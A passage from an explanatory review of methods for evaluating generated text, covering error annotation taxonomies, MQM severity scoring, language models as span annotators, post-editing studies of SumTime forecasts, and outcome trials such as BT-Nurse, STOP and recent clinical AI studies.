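| Category | Errors | All three annotators agreed | Share an automatic metric found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 67% | 34% |
| Wrong name | 105 | 71% | 39% |
| Wrong word | 80 | 36% | none |
| Context error | 19 | 37% | none |
| Not checkable | 6 | 17% | none |
| Other | 3 | 33% | none |
| No majority for any category | 21 | – | – |

The three annotators agreed closely on the categories, with a kappa of 0.79 after Thomson and Reiter had corrected markings that broke the instructions. They were less reliable at noticing errors. In 117 of the 418 cases, one annotator left the error unmarked, usually because they had missed it.

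The automatic metric, Relation Generation, extracts facts from a story and compares them with the game's data. It can only detect wrong names and numbers, and it missed most of those. By these figures, it found about 104 of the 418 errors, or a quarter. It couldn't handle the term "double-double", which means ten or more in exactly two statistics. It also couldn't handle half-game scores, because the data listed scores by quarter. Earlier papers had reported accuracy above 90% on this metric for systems like these.

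The newest of the three systems made 15 errors per story, compared with 20 or 21 for the other two, but it produced 11 of the 19 context errors. Each system described different games, so this is weak evidence about the systems. It does show how counting only total errors can miss a rise in misleading sentences.

### The category annotators couldn't use

In pilot tests, Thomson and Reiter also tried categories that were more linguistic, such as "incorrect referring expression". Some annotators struggled to understand them, so the final list has "wrong name" instead.

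The "wrong name" category covers Williams in place of Hill, which makes the sentence false. It doesn't cover "She takes insulin" in the text about Mrs Lee and her sister, which is true if "she" means the sister. An annotator who reads "she" as Mrs Lee might mark a context error, but one who reads it as the sister has no error to mark.

Majority voting can hide errors caused by ambiguous pronouns. If one annotator in three misreads the pronoun, the other two outvote them and the error disappears from the results. Outvoting one annotator is sensible when checking for a wrong number, because that person has probably made a mistake, but disagreement over a pronoun is the evidence that the text is unclear. To count these errors, an evaluation has to keep the minority readings.

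The failed pilot is a reason not to ask crowd workers to use the old vocabulary, but other annotators may still be able to apply the categories. The LQVSumm annotators could apply more concrete labels, such as a pronoun with no possible antecedent, though they also missed many errors. It would probably work better to ask readers plain questions about who did what and have a researcher sort the wrong answers into linguistic categories.

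Pronouns made errors hard to count even where the facts were plainly wrong. One story said that the Bucks led for most of the game "as they led by double-digits", when the Lakers were in front. "Bucks" is a wrong name, but it was unclear from Thomson and Reiter's instructions whether "they" is a second error.

### Fifteen lists of errors

Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, looked for common ground in 15 published error schemes, ten of them for machine translation. The smallest had five error types and the largest 45. At the top level they found almost complete agreement on three types of content error, which they define mainly by what would repair the text:

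- An omission can be fixed by adding something.
- An addition can be fixed by removing something.
- A substitution can be fixed by replacing something.

Below that level there was much less agreement. Huidrom and Belz also noticed that many schemes mixed in properties that any error can have, such as whether it concerns a name, a number or a negation, and whether it is major or minor. They moved these properties into separate labels, so an annotator can mark the same words as both "substitution" and "wrong number" instead of having to choose between them.

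Defining errors by how a writer would fix them fits the idea that categories should describe the text, and it works well for simple cases. It works less well when an error has more than one possible fix, as in the note that joins Mrs Lee's fall to her antibiotic. The writer could add the missing reason, which would make the error an omission, or separate the two events, a fix for which the taxonomy has no error type. Annotators also have to guess what the writer meant by a wrong phrase before they can call it a substitution.

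The merged taxonomy has no type for misleading joins or unclear references. Huidrom and Belz deliberately left out categories about discourse. One of the 15 schemes, which Zdeněk Kasner and Ondřej Dušek used in 2022, had a label for "incorrect fact merging", but the final list has no type by that name. This gap matters because neural systems still make these errors. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023), clinicians found mistakes in 18% of the facts in computer-written hospital summaries. Incorrect facts often came from "improper fusion of concepts", such as joining a patient's admission to HIV care.

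Huidrom and Belz hadn't yet tested the taxonomy with annotators. A consensus of published schemes also reflects what their designers needed, and most of those designers were evaluating translation, which doesn't require choosing which facts to include.

### Rules, neural networks and two language models

In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) then used part of the taxonomy to compare 15 systems that turned short lists of facts from WebNLG into text. A typical fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a song, "producer" and the producer's name. Three of the systems were rule-based, ten were neural systems trained for the task, and two were large language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with no extra training.

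Fifteen people each checked 30 texts, two from every system. They marked additions and repetitions in the text, but marked omissions in the input data, which solves the problem that a missing fact has no words to mark. The table gives the average number of errors for each fact in the input:

| Type of system | Omissions | Additions | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.137 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
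| Neural, trained for the task | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Large language models | 0.195 | 0.305 | 0.005 |

The rule-based systems had the lowest rates of omission and addition, while the language models added the most and repeated the least. The additions fit common complaints about hallucination, but the figures cover 60 texts from two models that are now very old.

Two poor neural systems account for most of the gap in errors between the rule-based and neural systems. NILC made 86 errors in its 30 texts and Huawei's system made 64. The other eight neural systems averaged 35, compared with 32 for the rule-based systems, and a neural system made the fewest errors of all, 25. Error counts vary much more within the neural group than between the two groups, so knowing that a system is neural doesn't help much in predicting its errors.

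Huidrom and colleagues also found that systems with more omissions tended to have more additions (a correlation of 0.715). They suggest that a system that omits an expected element may compensate by adding an unexpected one. A simpler possible explanation is that their instructions gave annotators no category for substitutions. If a text replaced "youth club" with "youth team", annotators marked one omission and one addition. Every substitution therefore raised both counts, which would produce a correlation even if systems were not compensating for omissions.

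Only one person annotated each text, so the study has no measure of agreement between annotators, and Thomson and Reiter's results suggest that one person will miss some errors. The task also limits what we can learn from the comparison about content selection. WebNLG systems are supposed to express every fact they receive, so none of the 15 had to decide whether a fact was worth mentioning.

### The precedent in machine translation

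Translation researchers have gone furthest in making error marking routine. Arle Lommel and colleagues developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) in the early 2010s as a framework of error types that a project can choose from. In the version that *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) reproduces, annotators mark each error, categorize it, and separately rate it as major or minor. A formula, rather than the annotators, then uses these markings to score each segment from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

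The weights vary somewhat by category, but a common simplified version, which *Not All Errors are Equal* (2022) takes from work by Markus Freitag and colleagues, counts a severe error as 5 and a minor one as 1:

penalty = 5 × severe errors + minor errors

If a severe error counts as five points and a minor error as one, a translation with two severe errors and three minor ones gets a penalty of 13. The ratio is a judgement, since nothing in language makes one mistranslation as bad as five clumsy phrases, but everyone can see and dispute it.

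Freitag's team did much to establish MQM in 2021, when they had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading systems. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a collection of translations into Sinitic languages, adapts MQM to nine error types, including omission, and two levels of severity. The 2024 round of WMT, the field's main annual competition, used a related method in which professional translators marked errors as major or minor.

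In a paper for the RetroEval symposium, Patrícia Schmidtová, Saad Mahamood and Ondřej Dušek searched 24,291 papers and found that, among those with human evaluation, the share using error span annotation rose from 3.7% in 2015 to 8.0% in 2025. They point out that WMT supplies large sets of human judgements against which researchers can test automatic metrics for machine translation. Other kinds of text generation have nothing comparable, and the three researchers recommend similar shared tasks for faithfulness.

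The translators' method would be harder to copy for omissions than for some other errors. To find an omission in a translation, an annotator can compare it sentence by sentence with the original. Someone checking a summary of Mrs Lee's record would first have to decide which facts the doctor needs.

### What makes an error severe

A scheme with severity levels needs a definition of "severe", and researchers have used several, so the same error can be severe under one and minor under another. *Not All Errors are Equal* calls an error severe if it changes the core meaning of the sentence. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) uses three levels based on how hard the error makes the text to understand. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) bases severity on how much harm could result if nobody notices the error.

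The note without the warfarin reads well, and no sentence in it has the wrong meaning. The omission would get the lowest severity under the first two definitions, if an annotator could mark it at all, and a high one under the third. For text that people act on, potential harm seems the only sensible basis for rating severity. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* also rates separately how easy each error is to spot, which is useful because a reader may catch an obvious error in time, such as a head scan mentioned without the fall that led to it.

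Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, defined severity by its cost to a business. They studied short "highlights" of hotels that a language model had written for the travel company trivago. Annotators marked content as incorrect, as not checkable against the hotel's description, or as misleading, meaning that it took information out of context. Experts at the company then graded 60 of the marked passages:

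| Business impact | Passages |
|---|---|
| None, because there was no actual error | 32 |
| Low: clients unlikely to complain | 13 |
| Medium: clients might complain | 13 |
| High: clients likely to want compensation, or serious damage to reputation | 2 |

Incorrect statements most often had the higher impacts, followed by uncheckable ones. That ranking suits hotels, where a slightly flattering description does a guest little harm. It may not apply to medicine, where a true but misleading sentence could affect treatment.

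Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowd workers and ran three pilot studies, at a total cost of nearly £800, but more than half of the marked passages contained no error. They also included obvious mistakes as attention checks, such as a highlight that listed views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, and only 24% of the workers passed. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long inputs with subjective judgements.

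Even careful annotators disagree about how severe an error is. In *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025), annotators checking summaries of product reviews reached 70% agreement, and most of their disagreements were about whether an error was major or minor. Clear rules about an error's consequences would probably help, as they did when Fox and colleagues defined what makes a missing medical fact critical.

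### Language models as annotators

If human annotators are expensive and unreliable, a language model could mark the errors instead. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave models the same instructions as human annotators and asked them to list each error with the exact words, a category and a reason. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had written from data.

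This scheme has six categories: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. "Misleading" covers statements that are technically true but leave out something important or distort the context. The note about Mrs Lee's fall and antibiotic would fit this category, so the scheme restores some of what the merged taxonomy lost.

Kasner and colleagues measured agreement between annotators by comparing the characters they marked. If one annotator marks "Boston Celtics" (14 characters) and another marks "the Boston Celtics" (18), the overlap is all of the first marking and 14/18 of the second, which gives an F1 of 0.88. Markings with different categories get no credit. The researchers also calculated gamma, which corrects for chance agreement and gives some credit for near misses. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

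| Comparison | F1 | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers with each other | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini with crowd workers | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with crowd workers | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o with crowd workers | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 with crowd workers | 0.18 | 0.11 |

These figures can't be compared directly with Thomson and Reiter's kappa of 0.79, which is much higher. The kappa measures agreement on categories after researchers had tidied up the markings, while F1 also falls whenever one annotator misses an error or marks a few extra words. The researchers, who had written the instructions, reached only 0.44 on a set of 12 texts.

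Low agreement between models and people could mean that either was wrong, or that each found different real errors. To find out, the researchers checked a sample of individual markings and rated 52 of 108 model markings and 49 of 108 human markings as correct. The human annotators had passed a qualifying test that only 50 of 230 candidates passed. The model sample contained equal numbers from every category, including rare ones, so 52 out of 108 isn't an estimate of overall accuracy. The models' correct markings overlapped only 24% with human markings in the same category, which suggests that people had missed many errors or labelled them differently.

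The models often made reasonable mistakes, such as calling a contradiction incoherent or a rounded number misleading. Clearer instructions could fix those. Other mistakes were worse, including claims that the data had no wind speeds when it did.

Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini. A developer can afford to check every text with o3-mini, but it would be unwise to trust the results unless experts check a sample.

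Schmidtová and colleagues were less encouraged by the hotel highlights. GPT-4o marked far too much, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very little but was usually right. They concluded that no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Their figures support this only for longer hotel descriptions, where two groups of people had an F1 of about 0.20 with each other and GPT-4o had less than 0.10 with either. For shorter descriptions, people reached 0.11 and GPT-4o between 0.10 and 0.15. Experts found that most of the human markings they checked were wrong, so agreement with those markings is weak evidence of how well a model finds errors.

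All these models are at least a year and a half old, and their successors are much more capable. Part of the difficulty, though, is getting a model to point at words. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compare three ways of doing it:

- In tagging, the model copies the whole text and puts tags around the errors.
- In indexing, it gives the position where each error starts and ends.
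- In matching, it quotes the wrong words and a program looks them up in the text.

Tagging was the most robust in their tests, although it requires the most output. Indexing works less well because models are bad at counting characters. When models copy a text, they tend to correct its mistakes, including factual ones, so a checker can remove the errors it should mark. Semin and colleagues prevent this in the matching method by allowing the model to produce only words that appear in the text. Matching also works poorly for unclear pronouns, since a note may contain "she" six times and the quotation doesn't show which one is wrong.

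None of these techniques finds a missing fact. Kasner and colleagues say that marking words is a poor way to evaluate omissions and recommend combining it with other methods. For Mrs Lee's notes, an evaluator could use a list of vital facts to catch the missing warfarin, then mark the text to catch the false connection between the fall and the antibiotic.

### Why researchers rarely analyse errors

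Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only five error analyses in 71 papers and blamed the way conferences work. A proper analysis takes a lot of time and space, but page limits are tight and reviewers accept papers without one, so researchers can improve their chances of acceptance more by spending the time on something else. Mahamood, Schoch and colleagues, who worked with van Miltenburg, followed this up in 2023 with a paper on the barriers to error analysis, based on a survey of other people and their own experience. They argue that the field should encourage error analysis and propose changes to how papers report errors.

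Their case is stronger because the teams who tried ran into difficulties. Thomson and Reiter needed 18 candidates to get three annotators, and Schmidtová and colleagues paid for markings that were mostly wrong. These difficulties are barriers too, and a longer page limit wouldn't remove them. Cheap automatic marking reduces the labour, but somebody still has to design categories that suit the task, check a sample and work out what the errors have in common.

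Outside pressure may eventually encourage error analysis more than appeals to researchers do. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, expects evaluations of safety and impact, and qualitative evaluations generally, to become much more important by 2036 because so many people will use the technology. Conferences could act sooner, and Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest allowing extra space for error analyses, as conferences already do for ethics statements. They also note that in 2018 COLING, a large computational linguistics conference, asked reviewers of engineering papers about error analysis and gave an award for the best error analysis.

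## Measuring what people do with the text: post-editing, decisions and trials

An annotator who marks an error as severe is predicting that it would matter to a reader. Researchers can test such predictions by observing how much of a text people rewrite, whether they follow its instructions correctly, and what they decide after reading it. This is extrinsic evaluation, whereas intrinsic evaluation judges only the text itself.

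Before neural text generation, researchers used evaluation methods that varied widely in how closely they resembled real use, from experts grading texts at a desk to a trial with 2,553 smokers.

### Blind grades from biologists

KNIGHT was a program that answered questions about plant biology from a database of more than 180,000 facts. *Developing and Empirically Evaluating Robust Explanation Generators* (Lester and Porter, 1997) describes a test of the program with two panels of biologists, none of whom knew that a computer was involved. Four experienced biologists each explained 15 topics for first-year students, and KNIGHT explained the same 60. Eight other biologists then graded the 120 explanations from A to F. All the texts had the same format, and no judge saw two explanations of the same topic.

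Counting an A as 4 and an F as 0, the average grades were:

| | KNIGHT | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 2.37 | 2.85 |
| Content | 2.65 | 2.95 |
| Organisation | 2.45 | 3.07 |
| Writing style | 2.40 | 2.93 |
| Correctness | 3.07 | 3.16 |

KNIGHT scored close to the biologists on correctness and furthest from them on organisation. Lester and Porter report the gap in organisation as not significant (p = 0.07). But their t statistic of 2.73 implies a p-value of about 0.007, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero and the gap was probably statistically significant.

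The result also depended heavily on which writer KNIGHT was compared with. The best writer averaged 3.60 on topics where KNIGHT averaged 1.93, while the weakest averaged 1.60 against KNIGHT's 2.07. A claim that a program writes as well as an expert therefore means little without some idea of how well the expert writes.

Blind grading removes prejudice against computers, but only one judge graded each explanation. The content grade covered both whether the information was adequate and whether it was focused, so a missing fact and padding could lower the same grade. The judges already knew the biology, and nobody tested whether first-year students learned anything from the explanations.

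### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

Grading takes people's time, so many researchers turned to automatic metrics. BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures how many word sequences a text shares with human reference texts. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), Reiter and Belz tested whether scores from BLEU and four similar metrics matched readers' judgments.

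The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, some written by human forecasters and others produced by generators such as SumTime, the weather program whose developers had studied what forecasters mean by "by evening". In the second experiment, 14 experienced forecast readers saw the weather data and rated texts from seven sources for clarity and accuracy, which included whether the content was appropriate. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts.

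The table shows how each metric correlated with the readers' average ratings across the seven sources:

| Metric | Clarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.58 | −0.28 |
| String-edit similarity | 0.57 | −0.29 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.43 | −0.31 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

Only the correlation between NIST and clarity was significant, and only by a lenient test. With seven sources, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to pass even that test, so a moderate relationship could have been missed. The individual scores show more clearly how the metrics differed from readers' judgments. Readers rated SumTime most accurate and a simple template program second, both ahead of the human forecasts, but all five metrics ranked the template program last and SumTime fifth or sixth.

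Reiter and Belz explain that such metrics measure how closely a text matches what writers do, whereas readers may want something else. They advise against using the metrics to judge content. This restriction is serious because their readers cared more about content than style. In an earlier test of SumTime, some readers found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate. They judged the more accurate forecast better overall in 55% of these cases and the easier one in 18%.

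These correlations don't apply to today's judge models, which don't count shared word sequences. Judge models should still be checked the same way, which requires ratings from the people the text is for, or data on what they do with it.

### Editing a wind forecast

A forecaster sending a text to a client has a practical reason to correct it. SumTime-Mousam, the version of SumTime in daily use, generated 150 draft forecasts a day for Weathernews. Forecasters corrected the weather data, ran the program, and edited its draft before sending the forecast to oil companies. The SumTime team compared the drafts with the final texts of 2,728 forecasts from the summer of 2003, about a million words in all.

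To do this automatically, they had to work out which part of the final text corresponded to which part of the draft. Their software first split each text into phrases that describe the wind at one time. One draft contained these:

- A1: "SW 20-25", a south-westerly wind of 20 to 25 knots
- A2: "backing SSW 28-33 by midday", an anticlockwise shift to the south-south-west with a stronger wind
- A3: "then gradually increasing 34-39 by midnight", a further rise in speed

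The forecaster's version had only two phrases:

- B1: SW 22-27
- B2: gradually increasing SSW 34-39

The software then scored every possible pair. It compared the phrases part by part, such as direction with direction and speed with speed:

match score = sum of (weight of the part × degree of match)

The degree of match is 2 for an exact match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none. A3 and B1 have nothing in common, so they score 0. A3 and B2 share "gradually", "increasing" and the speed. If the first two each have a weight of 1 and speed has a weight of 2 (invented values), the pair scores 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The software therefore paired A3 with B2 and A1 with B1. A2 had no partner, so it counted as a deleted phrase.

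Finally, the software labelled the differences within each pair. The forecaster replaced the speed in A1. In A3, the forecaster deleted "then" and "by midnight" and added "SSW".

The drafts contained 73,041 phrases. Forecasters left 60% of them unchanged and altered 30%. The software could not align the other 10%, which usually meant that the forecaster disagreed with the program's choice of content. The altered phrases contained 54,919 separate changes:

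| Change | Number | Share | What it usually suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added or deleted | 35,874 | 65% | A problem with aggregation or ellipsis |
| Data replaced, such as a wind speed | 10,781 | 20% | A content problem or wrong input data |
| Other words replaced | 8,264 | 15% | A problem with word choice |

The wind example shows why these figures can mislead by making aggregation and ellipsis look like the program's main weakness. Once the forecaster had removed A2, "then" no longer made sense, and "SSW" had to move into the next phrase. If the program had left out A2 itself, it would have written "gradually increasing SSW 34-39 by midnight", and the forecaster would only have needed to delete "by midnight". Two of the three changes to A3 therefore came from a content selection problem, although the table counts them under aggregation and ellipsis. The SumTime team found many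 such knock-on edits but didn't count them, so the true share of each kind of error is unknown.

An example from 14 July 2003 shows the kind of content problem found in the unaligned phrases. The wind stayed in the east-south-east, and its speed fell slowly from 12 knots to 8 by mid-afternoon, then rose to 13 by midnight. The program fitted straight lines to the speeds and reported a gradual fall followed by a rise. The forecaster treated the wind as steady with a temporary dip, and wrote that it would drop "for a time later". Both versions agree with the data, but the forecaster's is shorter and probably more useful to someone scheduling work on an oil rig.

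### Taste, haste and hidden checking

Individual forecasters edited from 4% to 93% of phrases, although the SumTime team had expected them to change only what was wrong. The one who edited 93% was among the most experienced and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. Three forecasters usually changed "easing" to "decreasing", while most of the others accepted it. Some left out the final time in a simple sentence, as in the wind example, and others kept it, so no program could have satisfied all of them.

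In a later blog post, *Human editing of NLG texts*, Reiter suspects that some edits made the forecasts worse for their users, because the program often chose words better than some of the forecasters did. Early results from a comprehension test fit this, as readers made fewer mistakes when a text combined content chosen by a human with words chosen by the program. If that result held up, the edits to content were the ones worth learning from.

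The team also estimated how much work the editing took. They counted 5 points for each word added or replaced and 1 for each word deleted, then divided the total by the score for writing every forecast from scratch. The result was 0.15, which suggests that editing drafts saved a lot of work. But they didn't measure time, and the estimate leaves out the work of reading and checking each draft. Reiter writes that checking a generated text for accuracy takes far more effort than fixing its language.

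*Post-edit Analysis of Collective Biography Generation* (Han, Radford and colleagues, 2017) found a different balance of edits in 10,320 short biographies from a commercial system that suggested sentences for editors to accept, change or ignore. Most of the editors' work went into choosing and adding content, and new sentences made up 60% of the final text. When editors kept a suggested sentence, they left 95% of its words unchanged, so a developer who looked only at corrections within sentences would have concluded that the system was nearly perfect. Many of the sentences that editors rejected entirely were about hobbies or social media, or named the only language a person spoke.

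Edits can reveal omissions, which is a clear advantage over checking claims, but only if the editor notices what is missing. For example, if a doctor adds warfarin to a draft note about Mrs Lee, the change shows that the draft left it out.

Developers can also make edits easier to interpret. The SumTime team recommended a pilot in which everyone edits the same texts, to show how much of the editing reflects personal taste. They also suggested asking editors why they made each change, and using software that makes knock-on changes automatically. These steps take preparation, but the editing adds no work for an evaluator if people have to do it anyway.

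### Following instructions and answering questions

Measuring how well people perform a task avoids relying on their opinions about style. Instructions are a good test of content selection because leaving out obvious steps makes them less tedious, and people can fill in those steps for themselves. *Cooperative Plan Identification* (Young, 1999) describes a program that was meant to find a short description of a plan that still worked. It drafted different descriptions and tested them against a model of how people understand them. People who followed its instructions made fewer mistakes and achieved more of their goals than people who followed instructions produced by other methods. Only 26 people took part, but the measure was the right one because a missing step counted against the program only if someone then went wrong.

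The GIVE challenges took this kind of test online. A player hunted for treasure in a virtual world while a program gave instructions in real time. In such a game, an ambiguous description can visibly send the player to the wrong object. Running the games over the internet made it practical to collect many of them, and the first challenge compared five programs using 1,143 games. *The First Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* reports that the organisers checked the internet results against a laboratory experiment. Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues (2011), in *Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, describe a later round with eight programs and 536 recorded games, which measured both how well players did and how they rated the programs.

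Evaluations of medical text more often have readers answer questions. In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace (2013) had 21 doctors and final-year medical students read about two cancer patients, using the hospital's own documents for one and three computer-written summaries for the other. The participants then answered ten questions whose answers a clinician would want before seeing the patient, such as when the cancer came back.

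Participants answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the full records. This difference was not significant, but they took about half as long with the summaries. None of them knew that a computer had written the summaries, and all were surprised to learn it.

Halving the time without losing accuracy is a useful result, but it covers only two patients and depends on which questions were asked. If a summary had left out a blood thinner and none of the ten questions covered such medicines, the omission would not have affected the score. Whoever writes the questions decides which omissions count, much as the writer of a nugget list does. The BT-45 experiment reduced this problem by asking staff what they would do for the baby, although a list of possible actions can also be incomplete.

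### BT-Nurse on the ward

The people who took the BT-45 test were away from the ward and couldn't see the babies. BT-45's successor, BT-Nurse, was tested for two months in an Edinburgh intensive care unit, where it summarised 12-hour shifts from live patient records (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, *BT-Nurse*). Nurses read summaries about babies in their care and said whether they agreed that the text was understandable, accurate and helpful.

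In 165 trials, each consisting of one nurse's view of one summary, nurses agreed that the text was understandable in 90% of cases, accurate in 70% and helpful in 59%. Their comments explain the drop. The researchers divided them into 237 separate points:

- 109 were about missing content.
- 46 were about incorrect content.
- 11 were about language.
- 8 were about the lack of a story or an overall picture.

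The rest were mostly general comments or other remarks about content. BT-Nurse covered only two of ten physiological systems, so it was never meant to include many of the missing facts. Even without those, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less. One nurse wrote that the baby was very small and the summary should have mentioned the size of the breathing tube. The program never reported tube size because it is usually unimportant. BT-45 had failed in the same way with faulty sensors.

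Software bugs caused most of the incorrect content. Some summaries listed problems that staff had already dealt with, because the program misread a table in the database.

This test had a more realistic setting than the BT-45 experiment, but it collected opinions, which are further from real use than what that experiment measured. Opinions can mislead. Reiter and Belz mention an earlier experiment in which medical staff preferred graphs to written summaries but were more likely to make correct decisions with the summaries. In another case, opinions were a better guide, because people's judgements of whether descriptions of objects had adequate content correlated strongly with how accurately others identified the objects. Readers' opinions therefore seem worth collecting, but they need checking against behaviour at least once for each kind of text.

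### The trial that found no benefit

A program called STOP wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking, an outcome that can be measured. Each smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire, and STOP used the answers to select the content of a four-page letter. The letter might mention the smoker's own reasons for stopping, for instance, or address a fear of gaining weight.

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 2,553 smokers through six medical practices in Aberdeen and randomly divided them into three groups. One group received STOP's tailored letters. Another received a standard letter, essentially what STOP produced from a blank questionnaire. The third received only a note of thanks. Six months later, 154 people said they had stopped smoking. The researchers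 asked them for saliva samples and could confirm 89 of the claims.

| Group | Smokers | Confirmed as having stopped | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 857 | 30 (3.5%) | 2.3% to 4.7% |
| Standard letter | 846 | 37 (4.4%) | 3.0% to 5.8% |
| No advice | 850 | 22 (2.6%) | 1.5% to 3.7% |

Tailoring the letters had no detectable benefit. The standard letter did better than no letter, but this result just missed significance after adjustment for differences between the groups (p = 0.07). The standard letter was still good value for a health service, at an estimated £89 for each extra person who stopped.

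The trial did not rule out a small benefit from tailoring. A standard calculation from these counts puts the tailored letter's effect between 2.7 percentage points worse and 1 point better than the standard letter's. The researchers had expected 8% of the untreated group to stop and designed the trial to detect a rise to 13%. The actual rate was 2.6%, so even doubling the number of people who stopped would have added less than three points.

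The tailored letter did better on several softer measures. Its readers were more likely to remember it (64% against 46%) and to keep it (29% against 19%). If the evaluation had used only these measures, the letter would have looked like a success. Memory was also an unreliable measure, since about a fifth of people who received no advice letter said they remembered one.

In *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, Reiter, Robertson and colleagues considered why STOP failed and listed four possible explanations:

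- The content of such a letter may hardly matter, as long as it seems to come from the smoker's doctor.
- Tailoring may require much more information than a questionnaire can collect.
- STOP may have tailored its letters badly.
- The letters may have helped some groups, such as heavy smokers, but the trial was too small to show it.

The third explanation has some support. Smokers' most common complaint about the content was that it gave too little practical advice on how to stop. Every standard letter had such advice, but STOP put it in only about a third of the tailored ones, following a theory about people's readiness to change. If the theory was wrong for these smokers, STOP's rules caused an omission in most of its letters. The trial can't confirm this because it never varied the advice alone.

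For developers, the main weakness of outcome trials is that they are less helpful than smaller tests for working out what to fix. The STOP trial showed a health service whether to send the letters, but the people who built STOP learned more about what to fix from tests in which, for example, they showed smokers pairs of letters. The results suggested that older people preferred more formal writing.

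### Why such tests are rare

The STOP trial took 20 months and cost £75,000, most of it for staff. It had to be large because few people stop smoking and each person gives only one yes-or-no result. Young's experiment could be much smaller because each person could make several mistakes. Reiter and Belz estimate that the BT-45 experiment cost about £20,000 and took six months, and that some experiments on identifying objects cost less than £1,000 each. Even these cost far more than running BLEU. The cost of paying annotators to mark errors is somewhere in between.

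Tests with doctors or ship's officers depend on goodwill as well as money. Reiter and Belz recruited 72 people within a few weeks to test SumTime, a system the participants might use themselves, but they needed several months to find 23 experts to help compare evaluation methods.

Researchers may also hesitate because the result could be bad. *Lessons from a failure*, a later paper about STOP, points out that AI papers rarely report negative results. The older field did publish some others, such as one for ILEX, which adapted museum labels to each visitor. Belz and Reiter (2005), in *Evaluation in NLG*, mention that visitors learned no more from the adapted labels. But if most failures go unpublished, the literature gives too favourable a picture.

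Surveys show that these methods are uncommon. Dimitra Gkatzia and Saad Mahamood (2015) found that up to 60% of recent research on text generation relied on automatic metrics. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2025) surveyed the main archive of computational linguistics papers and estimated that perhaps 0.1% evaluated a system's impact in real use. That is a stricter test than extrinsic evaluation, since a laboratory experiment like BT-45's wouldn't count. Even so, 0.1% is very low for a field whose products many people now use at work.

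### Doctors using language models

Medicine is an exception, because hospitals are used to running trials and doctors now edit drafts from language models every day. Some recent studies closely resemble the older ones.

Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to work as usual or with one of two programs that listen to consultations and draft notes. They measured the time doctors spent writing notes, which SumTime's edit counts could only approximate. One program reduced this time by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other by 1.7%, which was not significant. Doctors used the programs in only about a third of visits, so the saving per drafted note may have been larger. Both savings are much smaller than you would expect from SumTime's score of 0.15, perhaps because a doctor still has to read and check every draft.

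OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied how a language model affected clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a model that warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the warnings. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care, but patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they reported feeling afterwards.

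Both organisations had an interest in a good result, though independent review of the visits reduces that concern. As with STOP, opinions were enthusiastic but there was no clear effect on the final outcome. Here, though, decisions did improve, and a health benefit would be hard to detect because most patients at a primary care clinic get better anyway.

Speed matters more now than it did for STOP. Developers replace models every few months, so a 20-month trial would probably outlast the model it tested. Shorter trials can help, and so can measuring decisions instead of final outcomes. Evaluators can also collect edits continuously. A hospital that stores each draft alongside the signed note has the same kind of data that Weathernews had, for every model it adopts.

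People may approve drafts without noticing the errors in them. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages using drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

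Each of those untouched drafts would have counted as a success in an edit count like SumTime's. The forecaster who changed only 4% of phrases may have had excellent drafts or may have stopped reading them carefully, and the SumTime team didn't know which. The problem is probably worse for omissions, which are harder to notice. An evaluator can estimate how much editors miss by planting a few known errors, including omissions, and counting the corrections. Nobody should plant errors in real patients' notes, so this check has to use simulated cases, as Biro and colleagues did.
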